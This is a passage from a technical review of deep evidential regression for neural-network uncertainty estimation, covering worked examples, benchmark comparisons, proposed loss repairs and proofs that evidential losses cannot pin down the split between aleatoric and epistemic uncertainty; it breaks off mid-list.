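Suppose a network's last layer outputs the raw values 40, 1.85, 1.85 and 8.00 for a concrete specimen. The first value becomes γ unchanged. The other three pass through the softplus function, ln(1 + eˣ), which makes them positive, and the network then adds 1 to the result for α because the variances are finite only when α is above 1. This gives γ = 40, ν = 2, α = 3 and β = 8, the starting values of the earlier example.

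1. The prediction is 40 MPa.
2. The aleatoric variance is 8/2 = 4, and the epistemic variance is 4/2 = 2.
3. The total variance is 6, a standard deviation of 2.4 MPa.
4. The Student-t distribution has a scale of 2 and 6 degrees of freedom, so the 90% interval is 40 ± 1.94 × 2, or 36.1 to 43.9 MPa.

If the specimen breaks at 43 MPa during training, the NLL is 2.77. The penalty is 3 × (2 × 2 + 3) = 21. With λ = 0.01, it adds 0.21, for a total loss of 2.98. In kilopascals, the penalty would be a thousand times larger for the same evidence, while the NLL would change only by a constant. A value of λ can therefore be reused only between targets on similar scales.

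### The cubic curve

Amini and colleagues first trained small networks on noisy points from y = x³ with x between −4 and 4, and tested them from −6 to 6. With λ = 0.01, the epistemic uncertainty stayed low inside the training range and grew outside it. As λ decreased, the uncertainty outside the range fell to zero, so the growth depended on the penalty. The experiment shows that DER can give wider uncertainty beyond its training data, but it tested only one curve and the result required a suitable λ. Without data from outside the range, a user would have no direct way to find that λ.

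A reviewer of the paper worried that the penalty mixes the two kinds of uncertainty. Noisy points have large errors even when the prediction is as good as possible, so the penalty lowers ν there, which raises the epistemic estimate. In response, Amini and colleagues built a version of the curve with the most noise in the middle of the training range, and reported that DER kept the two kinds separate. But for this test they replaced the absolute error in the penalty with the standard score, which divides the error by the predicted spread. Their other experiments used the absolute error, so the result does not show that DER separates the two with its usual loss.

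### Nine small datasets

The next test used nine public datasets from the UCI repository, on subjects such as concrete strength, wine quality and the resistance of yacht hulls. Amini and colleagues randomly split each dataset into training and test parts 20 times and retrained the network each time. For dropout and ensembles, they copied the accuracy and NLL figures from earlier papers that followed the same procedure. The table gives the average NLL, where lower is better, with its standard error.

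| Dataset | Dropout | Ensemble | DER | Do the DER and ensemble ranges overlap? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston housing | 2.46 ± 0.06 | 2.41 ± 0.25 | 2.35 ± 0.06 | yes |
| Concrete | 3.04 ± 0.02 | 3.06 ± 0.18 | 3.01 ± 0.02 | yes |
| Energy | 1.99 ± 0.02 | 1.38 ± 0.22 | 1.39 ± 0.06 | yes |
| Kin8nm (robot arm) | −0.95 ± 0.01 | −1.20 ± 0.02 | −1.24 ± 0.01 | no |
| Naval | −3.80 ± 0.01 | −5.63 ± 0.05 | −5.73 ± 0.07 | yes |
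| Power plant | 2.80 ± 0.01 | 2.79 ± 0.04 | 2.81 ± 0.07 | yes |
| Protein | 2.89 ± 0.00 | 2.83 ± 0.02 | 2.63 ± 0.00 | no |
| Wine | 0.93 ± 0.01 | 0.94 ± 0.12 | 0.89 ± 0.05 | yes |
| Yacht | 1.55 ± 0.03 | 1.18 ± 0.21 | 1.03 ± 0.19 | yes |

Amini and colleagues describe DER as the top performer on negative log-likelihood (NLL) for all nine datasets, counting ties within statistical error. It had the lowest average NLL on seven, but its lead over ensembles exceeded the error ranges on only two. Dropout had the lowest prediction error on six. DER had a clearer advantage in speed, taking about 1 millisecond per prediction compared with about 3 to 4 for the other methods.

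The NLL depends on the Student-t distribution as a whole, so a network could assign all of the spread to noise, or nearly all of it to ignorance, and get the same score. Random splits also make the test points resemble the training points, so this experiment barely tests uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs. Part of DER's lead may come from the Student-t distribution's heavier tails. For an error of five standard deviations, a Gaussian gives an NLL of 13.4, while a Student-t distribution with the same variance and 6 degrees of freedom gives 7.7. A few outliers can therefore give DER the better score even if its variances are no better.

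### Depth from photographs

The largest experiment used NYU Depth v2, a dataset of indoor scenes with a measured distance for every pixel. Amini and colleagues trained a network with λ = 0.1 on more than 27,000 photographs to predict the inverse of the distance at each pixel. The training and test photographs came from different scans, but all showed indoor scenes.

*Deep Evidential Regression* compared stated probabilities with actual coverage at many levels and reported an average gap, the calibration error, of 0.033 for DER, 0.048 for ensembles and 0.126 for dropout. Error fell steadily as the most uncertain pixels were discarded, so the uncertainty estimates also helped identify less accurate predictions. DER was about as accurate as an ensemble of five networks, with typical errors of 0.024 and 0.023, and took 3 milliseconds per image instead of 10. The negative log-likelihood (NLL)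 was −1.13 for DER, −1.08 for the ensemble and −1.23 for five dropout runs, but these differences were small compared with the spread of about 0.3 or more in each result.

Two later groups repeated the training on the same dataset and got different results. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty Regularized Evidential Regression*, followed the original setup and measured a calibration error of 0.137 for DER, about four times the published figure. Charpentier, Borchert and colleagues (2021), in *Natural Posterior Network*, used a different network and calibration score, and found DER much better calibrated than dropout, at 1.05 against 4.03. DER was therefore well calibrated on indoor scenes in some training runs, but this seems to depend on the details of the setup.

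To test out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, Amini and colleagues gave the same networks outdoor driving scenes from the ApolloScape dataset. They averaged the predicted entropy over each image and compared the values for indoor and outdoor scenes. DER's entropy was clearly higher outdoors, and it separated the two sets about as well as the other methods' entropy did. The comparison tested only whether unfamiliar images receive higher uncertainty, and streets differ from kitchens and bedrooms in obvious ways. It did not test whether the intervals were wide enough for the errors made outdoors.

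They also altered the indoor test images with the fast gradient sign method, which shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the prediction error. Larger shifts increased both the errors and the uncertainty, and within an image the uncertainty stayed concentrated where the errors were. The alterations targeted only the prediction. An attacker could also try to keep the reported uncertainty low, but Amini and colleagues did not test this or offer DER as a defence.

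In their reply to the reviewers, Amini and colleagues agreed that nothing guarantees high epistemic uncertainty far from the training data, and they relied on their experiments instead. The two main limitations they name in the paper are the need to tune λ and the difficulty of removing only the misleading evidence.

### Repairs to the training

In DER, as in networks that learn a mean and a variance together, the network can reduce its loss by raising its uncertainty instead of improving its prediction. Suppose the network in the worked example misses by 10. Lowering ν from 2 to 0.1 cuts the NLL from 7.4 to 4.2 with no change in the prediction. It also reduces the pull of this example on γ from 0.56 to 0.25, so the prediction improves more slowly. Ulmer and colleagues describe how Oh and Shin addressed this problem in 2022 by adding a squared-error term that keeps pulling γ towards the target.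 For errors above a threshold, the term grows linearly rather than quadratically, which limits its conflict with the NLL.

Ye and colleagues found a different fault, which concerns α. Softplus is almost flat for very negative inputs, so changing the raw output there barely changes α. At a raw output of −5, α is 1.0067, the aleatoric variance is about 149 times β, and the training signal that corrects α shrinks to 0.7% of its normal size. With a function that outputs exactly zero for negative inputs, the signal would vanish. Examples in this region therefore keep an extremely high uncertainty. The NLL can still correct the prediction γ for these examples, so Ye and colleagues' conclusion that the network cannot learn from them is too strong.

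Their fix adds the term −λ₁ |y − γ| ln(exp(α − 1) − 1) to the loss. The logarithm inverts the softplus and recovers the raw output for α, so the term raises that output with a gradient of magnitude λ₁ |y − γ|, even where softplus is flat. This opposes the original penalty, which lowers α when the error is large. If λ₁ is at least λ, the new term outweighs the penalty's effect on α everywhere, though the penalty still lowers ν.

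To test the repair, Ye and colleagues started training with α close to 1 for every example. On NYU Depth v2, the calibration error was 0.226 for standard DER and 0.024 with the new term. From an ordinary start, the errors were 0.137 and 0.029, and training on the NLL alone gave 0.198. The original penalty was therefore better than none, and the new term improved calibration even from an ordinary start. These tests measured total uncertainty on mostly familiar scenes, not how well its two parts were separated.

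Evidential classifiers have the same problem. *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (Pandey, Choi and Yu, 2025) shows that the function used to keep the evidence positive affects how strongly learning stalls. An exponential function gives a stronger learning signal than softplus when evidence is near zero.

*Uncertainty quantification in neural network-based glucose prediction for diabetes* (2026) changes the penalty itself. It returns to the Kullback–Leibler divergence but avoids the undefined case by giving the reference distribution the same γ and ν as the network's output, with α = 1 and a β chosen for the task. It multiplies this divergence by the error. Because γ and ν match, the terms containing them cancel, so the penalty restrains α and β but not ν, on which the split between aleatoric and epistemic variance depends.

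### Several targets at once

Meinert and Lavin extended DER to targets with several components, such as a position in a plane. They replaced the variance with a covariance matrix, which also describes how the errors in different components are related. They replaced the NIG distribution with its multivariate version, the normal-inverse-Wishart distribution. They dropped the evidence penalty and instead fixed the ratio between the virtual observations for the mean and those for the covariance, so the network learns a single count. A network with n targets needs n(n + 3)/2 + 1 outputs, which is six for a position in a plane.

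Because the ratio is fixed, the method can show where epistemic uncertainty is relatively high or low, but the user must set its overall size by other means.

Meinert and Lavin criticised the cubic test because a network has no way to learn how uncertain to be in a region without data. They instead placed 300 noisy points around a circle, with fewer points on one side, and trained 100 networks. On average, the learned count fell where the points were sparse, as it should, though not in every network. With fewer than 300 points the networks overfitted, and with many more the count was high everywhere. The method therefore detected sparse data within the training range, but the test did not cover inputs outside it.

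Few papers have followed up on this version. *PRESCRIBE* (2025), a paper on how single cells respond to interventions, cites it as the only multivariate study of its kind. *Trust It or Not* (2026), which reconstructs three-dimensional scenes from images, instead applies the original loss and penalty to each coordinate separately. This is simpler but assumes errors in the three coordinates are independent.

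### Learning the evidence from other sources

Malinin and colleagues developed regression prior networks at about the same time as DER. These networks output a normal-Wishart distribution, which is very similar to DER's, but they learn from additional information about when to be uncertain. One version trains on both ordinary and OOD examples. Its loss pushes the output toward a high count for ordinary examples and toward a broad default distribution for OOD examples. The other version first trains an ensemble, then trains a single network to reproduce the spread of the ensemble's means and variances. This keeps most of the ensemble's information while running only one network, and it requires no OOD data.

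Malinin and colleagues compared both versions with DER on NYU Depth v2 and on KITTI, a dataset of road scenes, using photographs of bedrooms as OOD inputs. They measured epistemic uncertainty as the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between plausible Gaussians, which does not depend on the scale of the distances. The table shows the probability that a bedroom photograph received higher epistemic uncertainty than a familiar one, where 0.5 is chance.

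| Method | Trained on NYU (indoor) | Trained on KITTI (roads) |
|---|---|---|
| DER | 0.638 | 0.005 |
| Ensemble of five | 0.672 | 0.822 |
| Prior network taught by the ensemble | 0.806 | 0.868 |
| Prior network trained with OOD data | 0.199 | 1.000 |

After training on roads, deep evidential regression (DER) almost always gave lower uncertainty for bedrooms than for roads. Malinin and colleagues trace this to the evidence penalty. Objects in the bedroom photographs looked very close to the camera, and the network had learned to assign high evidence to short distances because its absolute errors there were small. Training with out-of-distribution (OOD) data gave perfect detection in one case and failed badly in the other, so its success depends heavily on which examples the user chooses.

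Charpentier and colleagues instead derive the evidence from how common an input is in the training data. Their natural posterior network works in four steps:

1. An encoder compresses the input into a short list of features, z.
2. One output layer predicts the mean and variance of the target from z.
3. A normalising flow, a network that learns a probability density, gives the density p(z) of such features in the training data. The evidence is n = N × p(z), where N is a fixed budget.
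4. Bayes' rule combines the prediction, with weight n, and a vague prior, with weight 1.

A density must integrate to one, so raising it around the training data lowers it elsewhere. DER's loss has no such constraint. Suppose the prior mean is 0 and the output layer predicts 2. With evidence n = 99, the final prediction is 1.98. With n = 0.1, it is 0.18, with nearly the full variance of the prior, much as a Gaussian process returns to its prior far from the data. Charpentier and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions on the encoder and the density, the evidence falls to zero for almost any input as it moves infinitely far from the training data. The proof does not cover how quickly the evidence falls at moderate distances.

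They trained models on the concrete dataset and measured how well epistemic uncertainty identified inputs from the robot-arm dataset, on a scale where 100 is perfect. DER scored 34, dropout 64, and both ensembles and the natural posterior network 100. In a more realistic test, they predicted bicycle rentals after training only on summer data. For winter days, DER scored 17, dropout 15, ensembles 42 and the natural posterior network 55. For spring days, which are more like summer, ensembles scored only 21 and the natural posterior network 23. On indoor depth, DER remained slightly better in both accuracy and calibration.

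Ulmer and colleagues judge that natural posterior networks match or outperform DER, ensembles and dropout for regression, but caution that papers differ so much in their tests that fair comparisons are hard. *ELECTRIC* proposes an intermediate design in which the network predicts a number of observations, their mean and their scatter, and exact Bayesian formulas convert these into the NIG parameters. This makes the parameters consistent with each other, but the network still has to learn the number of observations.

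Density-based evidence also depends on what information the encoder keeps. Charpentier and colleagues give the example of a network that classifies objects by shape. If its features contain no information about colour, changing an object's colour does not alter the density, so the network outputs as much evidence as before.

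## Mathematical analysis: what the evidential loss can and cannot determine

DER reports aleatoric and epistemic variance separately, but it learns both from data in which each input usually has only one observed target. Since 2022, several groups have worked out what a model can learn from such data by minimizing a given loss. For DER, the data determine the prediction and the total spread but not how the spread divides into the two variances. Other evidential methods use different losses and have related problems.

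### Different splits with the same fit

DER's NLL compares only the Student-t distribution with the target. In that distribution, ν and β appear only in the squared scale, β(1 + ν)/(να), so they affect the fit only through the combination

c = β(1 + ν)/ν

If ν and β change together so that c stays the same, the predictive distribution does not change. Meinert, Gawlikowski and Lavin (2022), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression*, identify this as the method's central fault. The table shows three settings with α = 2 and a scale of 1.

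| ν | β | Aleatoric variance | Epistemic variance | Total variance | Epistemic share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20/11 | 1.82 | 0.18 | 2 | 9% |
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 2/11 | 0.18 | 1.82 | 2 | 91% |

All three settings give the same probability density at every possible target. If the target is one unit from the prediction, for example, the NLL is 1.54 in each case. Their prediction intervals are also identical, so they have the same coverage and sharpness. But a user who saw an epistemic share of 9% would conclude that collecting more data would hardly help, while one who saw 91% would expect it to remove most of the uncertainty. The share is 1/(1 + ν), and the fit does not determine ν.

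Wang (2026), in *Theoretical Study on the Evidential Learning-based Variational Autoencoder*, finds the same freedom in a network that compresses and reconstructs data. Wang shows that adding a prior selects one value of ν for each fit, but the formula for this value contains the prior's parameters.

Suppose training adds a small penalty for the Kullback–Leibler divergence from a default NIG distribution. If the default is the table's setting with ν = 10, the penalty is zero for that setting and positive for the other two, so training selects an epistemic share of 9%. If the default is the setting with ν = 0.1, the same data and the same fit give a share of 91%.

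### The penalty pushes ν towards zero

DER's penalty, λ|y − γ|(2ν + α), also distinguishes between solutions with the same NLL. For a target one unit from the prediction, it equals 22λ at ν = 10, 4λ at ν = 1 and 2.2λ at ν = 0.1. The NLL is the same at all three, so the total loss is lowest at ν = 0.1. For any nonzero error, the loss keeps falling as ν and β shrink together toward zero. The epistemic share then approaches 100% and the aleatoric variance approaches zero.

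More data would not change this. Even with a million examples of the same concrete mix, noise would keep the individual errors above zero, so the penalty would still push ν down. A network that minimised DER's loss perfectly would assign almost all uncertainty to ignorance, even where it had nothing left to learn. Meinert and colleagues conclude that a loss that can be minimised independently of the data provides no information about the four parameters. This is right about the split between ignorance and noise, but too strong for the prediction and the total spread, which depend on the data.

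Training usually stops well short of this minimum. Meinert and colleagues attribute DER's plausible results to how training proceeds. The penalty's gradient with respect to ν is 2λ|y − γ|, so it lowers ν fastest where the early errors are largest, and it shrinks as the predictions improve. Lowering ν also widens the Student-t distribution, and the NLL gradient opposes this widening until β has adjusted. The final ν therefore depends partly on how quickly the network learned each region. It can resemble a measure of epistemic uncertainty, because a network often learns regions with few examples late, but it also depends on the starting weights, the learning rate and when training stops.

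Meinert and colleagues propose using the width of the Student-t distribution as the aleatoric uncertainty and 1/√ν as the epistemic uncertainty. The width is 1 in all three rows of the table, so the aleatoric estimate no longer depends on the arbitrary split, although it includes any spread that comes from ignorance. The epistemic estimate still ranges from 0.32 to 3.2 across the same rows.

They also replace the Student-t distribution with a Gaussian of variance σ² = β/ν, which gives the loss

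ln σ² + (1 + λν)(y − γ)²/σ²

This loss is simpler but has the same fault. If σ² stays fixed, reducing ν lowers the loss for any error other than zero.

### What one observed outcome can reward

Proper scoring rules are losses that reward honest probability forecasts. Under such a loss, a forecaster who believes that the chance of rain is 70% does best by stating 70%. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) ask whether any loss does the same for second-order distributions.

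Suppose a forecaster's actual belief is the second-order distribution Q. The expected loss of a report is its average loss over outcomes y, where each y is drawn from a distribution p that is itself drawn from Q. A loss is proper if no report has a lower expected loss than Q itself, and strictly proper if every other report has a higher one.

The table of splits shows why no loss computed from single outcomes can be strictly proper here. Forecasters who hold the beliefs in its three rows all predict the same Student-t distribution for the outcome, so any given report has the same expected loss for each of them. If reporting an epistemic share of 9% is the best choice for a forecaster who believes it, it is also the best choice for one who believes 91%.

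Without a penalty, the Student-t NLL is proper only in the weaker sense, because the true belief has the same expected loss as every other belief that implies the same distribution of outcomes. Bengs and colleagues prove that two broad kinds of loss are not proper even in this sense. The first kind ranks reports only by how close their mean is to the target. The second gives some vague report a lower average loss than a correct report that is fully certain.

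DER's loss is the kind that penalises certainty even when it is correct. Certainty about the mean requires an infinite ν, which makes the penalty infinite whenever noise moves the target away from the prediction. A network that predicted the true Gaussian would therefore have a lower loss if it output a finite ν, even though this indicates uncertainty about the mean. The theorem does not cover every loss, so Bengs and colleagues write only that there "seems to be" no suitable one.

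They trace the problem to a mismatch between the forecast and the data. A second-order forecast describes which Gaussians are plausible, so scoring it directly would require a sample of Gaussians. But each input has only one true Gaussian, and the dataset contains a single number drawn from it. They conclude that learning about epistemic uncertainty requires a prior.

### Retraining as a yardstick

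Since nobody can observe epistemic uncertainty, it is not obvious what a correct estimate would be. Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, propose comparing it with the results of retraining:

1. Draw a fresh training set of N examples from the same source.
2. Train an ordinary network that predicts a mean and a variance.
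3. Record its prediction for the input x.
4. Repeat many times. The spread of the recorded predictions is the reference distribution at x.

Suppose the noise variance is 4 and the training set contains n specimens of one concrete mix. If the network learns their average strength, the variance of its predicted mean across training sets is 4/n, which is 0.4 for 10 specimens and 0.004 for 1,000. DER's epistemic variance is its aleatoric variance divided by ν, so it matches the reference distribution when ν = n. ν would then be a real count of relevant examples, as the virtual-observation reading suggests.

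The comparison requires fresh training sets, which are available only in simulations, so it is useful for research but users cannot run it on their own data. Jürgens and colleagues also caution that the reference distribution is not the true epistemic uncertainty, because it depends on the network, the loss and the training algorithm.

The reference distribution also misses errors that all retrained networks share. Haußmann and colleagues list four sources of epistemic uncertainty, and *Position* (2025), a paper on why epistemic estimates are incomplete, adds systematic bias in the estimate. The spread across retrained networks reflects only which training sample was drawn and, in practice, the randomness of training. If all the retrained networks extrapolate in the same wrong way, an evidential network could match the reference distribution perfectly and still be overconfident.

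Jürgens and colleagues prove that evidential methods need not meet even this limited standard. They show that for losses like DER's, without the penalty, several NIG distributions always give the same predictive distribution. The best fit is therefore not unique, and the loss does not select the solution closest to the reference distribution. The same holds for the Dirichlet distributions that evidential classifiers use.

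Even a unique solution would not be enough. For count data, evidential methods use gamma distributions, and the predictive distribution uniquely determines their parameters. But Jürgens and colleagues point out that fitting then gives the parameters that best describe the scatter of the counts, which need not match the variation between training sets.

A similar problem affects two attempts to remove the freedom in regression. The multivariate version by Meinert and Lavin fixes the ratio between the two kinds of virtual observations, and the alternative design in *ELECTRIC* computes both ν and α from a single predicted count. In both cases, changing ν also changes α, which affects the shape of the predictive distribution. Without a further penalty, the data then determine the count through the heaviness of the tails, so the count is well defined but measures the shape of the noise. For example,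 if the noise follows a Student-t distribution with 4 degrees of freedom and the design sets ν = 2α, the best fit is α = 2 and ν = 4, and the epistemic share remains 20% however many examples the network is trained on. If the noise is Gaussian, the best α grows without limit and the share falls towards zero.

### Losses that average over plausible Gaussians

DER first averages the plausible Gaussians and then computes the NLL of the result. Many other evidential methods compute the NLL of each plausible Gaussian and then average these losses. For an NIG distribution, the average loss on one example is

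½ [α(y − γ)²/β + 1/ν + ln β − ψ(α) + ln 2π]

where ψ is the digamma function, the derivative of ln Γ. The parameter ν appears only in the term 1/ν, so the loss falls as ν grows, whatever the target is. Without a penalty, ν therefore goes to infinity and the epistemic variance to zero, the opposite of what DER's penalty does.

Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) had already found this collapse in classification, using a coin as the simplest case. After seven heads in ten tosses, the average loss is lowest when the second-order distribution puts all its weight on a 70% chance of heads. The same is true after 7,000 heads in 10,000 tosses, so the reported uncertainty about the coin is zero even when there have been only ten tosses. Jürgens and colleagues extend the result to regression and counts. If the network is flexible enough and the ordinary loss is convex, one of the lowest-loss solutions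 puts all the weight on a single distribution at every training input.

Methods of this type prevent the collapse with a penalty that favours spread-out second-order distributions. A common choice subtracts λ times the entropy of the NIG distribution from the loss. In this entropy, ν appears only in the term −½ ln ν, so the part of the total loss that depends on ν is

1/(2ν) + (λ/2) ln ν

Its minimum is at ν = 1/λ, which depends on neither the input nor the size of the dataset. For noise with a true variance of 4, minimising over α and β as well gives the values in the table.

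| λ | ν | Aleatoric variance | Epistemic variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 8.00 | 0.80 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 4.21 | 0.042 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 4.02 | 0.0040 |

These values do not depend on the number of training examples, as long as the network can reach the minimum of the average loss. Even the aleatoric estimate depends on λ, and at λ = 0.1 it is twice the true noise variance.

Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, prove a general version of this result. Write θ for the parameters of an ordinary distribution, such as the mean and variance of a Gaussian, and p(θ) for the prior. Training aims at the second-order distribution

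p*(θ | x) ∝ p(θ) exp((1/λ) E[ln p(y | θ)])

where the expectation runs over the true distribution of targets at x. This is what Bayes' rule would give after 1/λ typical observations at that input. Real Bayesian updating would use the number of observations actually made, but here the user sets the number in advance by choosing λ.

As Shen and colleagues state, the theorem does not cover DER, because DER uses a different loss. It does cover other evidential regression methods, including natural posterior networks and the version of regression prior networks that learns directly from targets.

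The theorem describes the best solution for a fully flexible network with unlimited data, and real networks may not reach it. For example, a natural posterior network derives its evidence from a density that must integrate to one, so it cannot freely assign the same evidence to every input. The theorem also implies little about inputs that never occur in training, because the loss does not include them.

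Jürgens and colleagues describe λ as setting an uncertainty budget. Minimising a loss plus a penalty is the same as minimising the loss while keeping the penalty below a limit, so choosing λ fixes the total epistemic uncertainty for the training points. One value of λ cannot suit all regions of the data. A region with 1,000 similar examples needs a ν of about 1,000, and one with 10 needs about 10, but the entropy penalty pushes ν towards 1/λ in both.

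Their theorem on the budget is fairly weak because it shows only that, for any source of data, the result differs from the reference distribution for at least one λ and one input. It also assumes a penalty based on the divergence from a fixed distribution, and DER's penalty does not have this form. Shen and colleagues' theorem is more informative for the losses it covers because it gives the target for every λ.

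The user could instead make λ smaller as the dataset grows, an option Bengs and colleagues considered in 2022. With λ = 1/N, the target for ν would rise with the number of examples, as it should. But the target would reflect the size of the whole dataset at every input, even those with few examples nearby, and the user's rule for choosing λ would still determine the amount of uncertainty.

Besides the collapse without a penalty, Bengs and colleagues (2022) presented two theorems about penalties that are too large or too small. Shen and colleagues found errors in both proofs, which treat the entropy of a point mass as zero. For a continuous quantity, it is minus infinity. The theorem about small penalties fails, but the conclusion that uncertainty does not vanish with more data holds for any penalty weight above zero, which is a stronger result than the original.

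The accompanying simulation is also weaker evidence than it seems. With λ = 1 and a fair coin, the reported entropy fell from 9.6 after ten tosses to 3.2 after 100,000, where about 10 would mean complete ignorance. Ordinary Bayesian updating gives this result if the penalty is added once for the whole dataset, but evidential networks add it for every example.

### Rankings, priors and useful heuristics

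Defenders of evidential methods can accept all of this and reply that users often need only a ranking. Detecting unfamiliar inputs requires only that they receive higher uncertainty than familiar ones. Jürgens and colleagues suggest that this is why evidential methods do well on such tasks, and Meinert and colleagues likewise think that only relative changes in DER's epistemic estimate are meaningful.

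The mathematics does not guarantee that the epistemic estimates are all wrong by the same factor, so even their ranking may be wrong. DER's likelihood does not determine ν at any input, so a common input could have an epistemic share of 9% and a rare one 91%, or the reverse, with the same fit. The losses that average over Gaussians have the same target ν at every training input. Epistemic variance then equals aleatoric variance times λ, so ranking training inputs by epistemic variance only ranks them by noise.

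A useful ranking must therefore come from something other than the minimum of the loss, such as the course of training, how the network extrapolates, or a density model. Such a ranking may still work well, but only tests can show this. Some decisions also depend on the size of the estimate. For example, an engineer deciding whether 50 more specimens are worth their cost needs to know how much of the variance they would remove.

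Another reply is that Bayesian methods also depend on a choice made in advance, the prior. Bengs and colleagues agree that some prior is unavoidable. But a Bayesian network has one prior for the whole dataset, and its influence fades as the number of examples grows. Suppose the noise variance is 4 and two analysts estimate a mean strength, one with a prior variance of 100 and the other with 1. After 10 specimens their epistemic variances are 0.40 and 0.29, and after 1,000 both are 0.0040. An evidential penalty is added for each example, so it grows with the data and its influence does not fade. The reply is stronger far from the training data, where the Bayesian answer also depends mostly on the prior.

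The most practical defence is that a heuristic can be useful without an exact theory. *ELECTRIC* takes this view and holds that the NIG parameters should be tested on calibration, how well uncertainty tracks error, and the quality of the reconstructed scans. The defence is reasonable for the total uncertainty, which these tests do examine. But calibration cannot validate the split, because all three settings in the table of splits have the same coverage. The correlation between epistemic variance and error can show whether the estimate finds difficult inputs, but those inputs may be difficult because of noise. Testing whether more data would reduce the uncertainty requires varying the amount of data or using labels that contain more information.

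### Information that would settle the split

One source of such information is variation between models. Shen and colleagues argue that evidential methods fail because they use a single trained model and don't account for how different that model could have been. Their remedy, bootstrap distillation, trains 100 ordinary models on random subsets that each contain 80% of the data. A single evidential network then learns to reproduce the spread of their predictions. This spread shrinks as the dataset grows, so the network has a meaningful target. The negative results on scoring rules do not apply, because the loss compares the network's output with a distribution of predictions instead of one outcome.

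Shen and colleagues developed the method for classification. Training it takes about as much computation as training a very large ensemble, although predictions remain fast. The subsets also overlap heavily, so the spread between their models is smaller than it would be between models trained on fresh datasets. For a simple average, the variance across subsets containing 80% of the data is only a quarter of the variance across fresh datasets of the full size.

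Repeated measurements provide another kind of information. In *Do You Understand Epistemic Uncertainty?*, Foglia, Bobbia and colleagues (2025) train a model on two labels for each input, such as the strengths of two cylinders made and cured in the same way. The noise in the two labels is independent given the input, so if the model's prediction for the second label changes after it receives the first, the model must have lacked some information about the input.

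Suppose a model cannot distinguish two equally common recipes, whose mean strengths are 38 and 42 MPa, each with a noise variance of 4. It predicts 40 MPa for both. The variance between the recipes' means is also 4, so the total variance is 8. Only this total can be estimated from single labels. But two cylinders of the same recipe tend to fall on the same side of 40 MPa, and the covariance of their strengths across the two recipes is 4, which is the epistemic part of the total. If the first cylinder breaks at 44 MPa, the recipe is probably the stronger one, and the best prediction for the second rises to 41.9 MPa. A model that could tell the recipes apart would predict 42 MPa for the stronger one before and after seeing the first result.

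The method needs only one network with an extra input:

1. For each training input x, the network learns to predict the first label y₁ from x alone.
2. It also learns to predict the second label y₂ from x and y₁ together. The loss is the sum of the two NLLs.
3. For a new input, the network predicts a mean μ(x) and a variance, and the user draws M possible labels yₘ from this distribution.
4. The network receives each yₘ as its extra input and predicts a new mean μ(x | yₘ).
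5. The epistemic variance is the covariance (1/M) Σ yₘ μ(x | yₘ) − μ(x)².

Foglia and colleagues prove that this covariance equals the variance of the true means among the inputs the model treats as the same, provided the model is calibrated for pairs of labels. They also prove that copying a single label to make a pair does not work, because the two labels are then perfectly correlated and the covariance equals the total variance, which is 8 in the recipe example.

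Pairs of labels that share an unknown mean would also resolve DER's ambiguity, because their covariance under the NIG distribution is β/(ν(α − 1)), which is DER's epistemic variance. The three settings that give identical predictions for one label imply correlations of 9%, 50% and 91% between two labels.

Foglia and colleagues checked the method on 1,000 artificial inputs between −6 and 6, each with two labels. The true curve was x sin x, and the noise was strongest at x = 0, with a standard deviation of 1.5, and faded towards both ends. When the model was trained on real pairs, its estimated epistemic uncertainty was large only outside the training range, while its predicted variance peaked at x = 0. When it was trained on copied labels, the epistemic estimate also peaked there, as the theorem predicts. Changing the maximum standard deviation of the noise to 1 or 3 did not noticeably affect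 the epistemic estimate from real pairs.

This result supports the claim that pairs separate noise from model error within the training range. The large values outside that range are encouraging, but the theorems do not cover them because they assume a calibrated model, and calibration is not guaranteed on unfamiliar inputs. A strong predicted correlation is still a valid warning on such inputs, since two independent measurements of the same input cannot be correlated. But a correlation near zero does not show that the prediction is reliable, because the network may ignore the first label even when it is wrong.

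In two experiments with real measurements, Foglia and colleagues found that the estimated covariance was larger on conditions left out of training. In the first, they trained a network on the forces on a wing section at four air speeds from 7.3 to 14.1 metres per second, then tested it at 4.7. The average covariance was about 13 times as large as on the training data, although it varied greatly between the five runs. In the second, on drone noise, they left all propellers with a given number of blades out of the training data. The covariance was 2.4 times the training value for two blades, which is at the edge of the range, and 1.5 times for three blades, which lie between designs the network had seen. The predictions were also worse for two blades. These experiments show that the estimate rises where it should, but not that its size is correct, because the true epistemic variance is unknown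 in both.

The main drawback is that the method needs a second label for each input. Laboratories often repeat measurements anyway, but many datasets contain only one target per input. The repeats must also be independent. Foglia and colleagues made their drone pairs by splitting each recording in half, so a misplaced microphone would shift both labels in the same way. The method could then wrongly count this shared error as something the model had failed to learn.

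## Simulations in which the true uncertainty is known

Most real datasets contain only one target per input, so researchers can seldom tell how noisy the measurements are. Meinert and colleagues point out that epistemic uncertainty is not a property of the data, so no measurement can supply its true value. In a simulation, researchers choose both the function and the noise, so they can compare an aleatoric estimate with its true value. To check an epistemic estimate, they first have to decide what the correct answer would be.

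### How DER's estimates form during training

Meinert and colleagues repeated the cubic test from the original DER paper with 50 networks, each from a different random start. They set λ to 0.01 and trained the networks on 1,000 points with x between −4 and 4 and a constant noise standard deviation of 3. As in the original paper, the epistemic estimate was large outside the training range, although it varied between networks.

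The aleatoric estimate was wrong even where data were plentiful. It should have been 3 at every x, but it peaked at only about 0.7. The width of the Student-t distribution was close to 3, so the networks had learned the scale of the noise but misclassified nearly all of it as epistemic. Since α settled near 2, DER's formulas imply that ν was at most about 0.03 and that the epistemic share of the variance was at least 97%. At the peak, this corresponds to an epistemic variance of about 17.5. For comparison, an ordinary cubic polynomial fitted to 1,000 such points has an average epistemic variance of 0.036. A network's greater flexibility is unlikely to explain a difference that large.

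The small ν is no surprise, since DER's penalty keeps pushing it towards zero. How far it falls depends on the course of training, in which Meinert and colleagues saw roughly three phases:

1. At first the errors are large. A wider distribution fits them better, so the NLL and the penalty both lower ν.
2. As the errors shrink, the distribution becomes too wide. The NLL now narrows it, which works against a further fall in ν.
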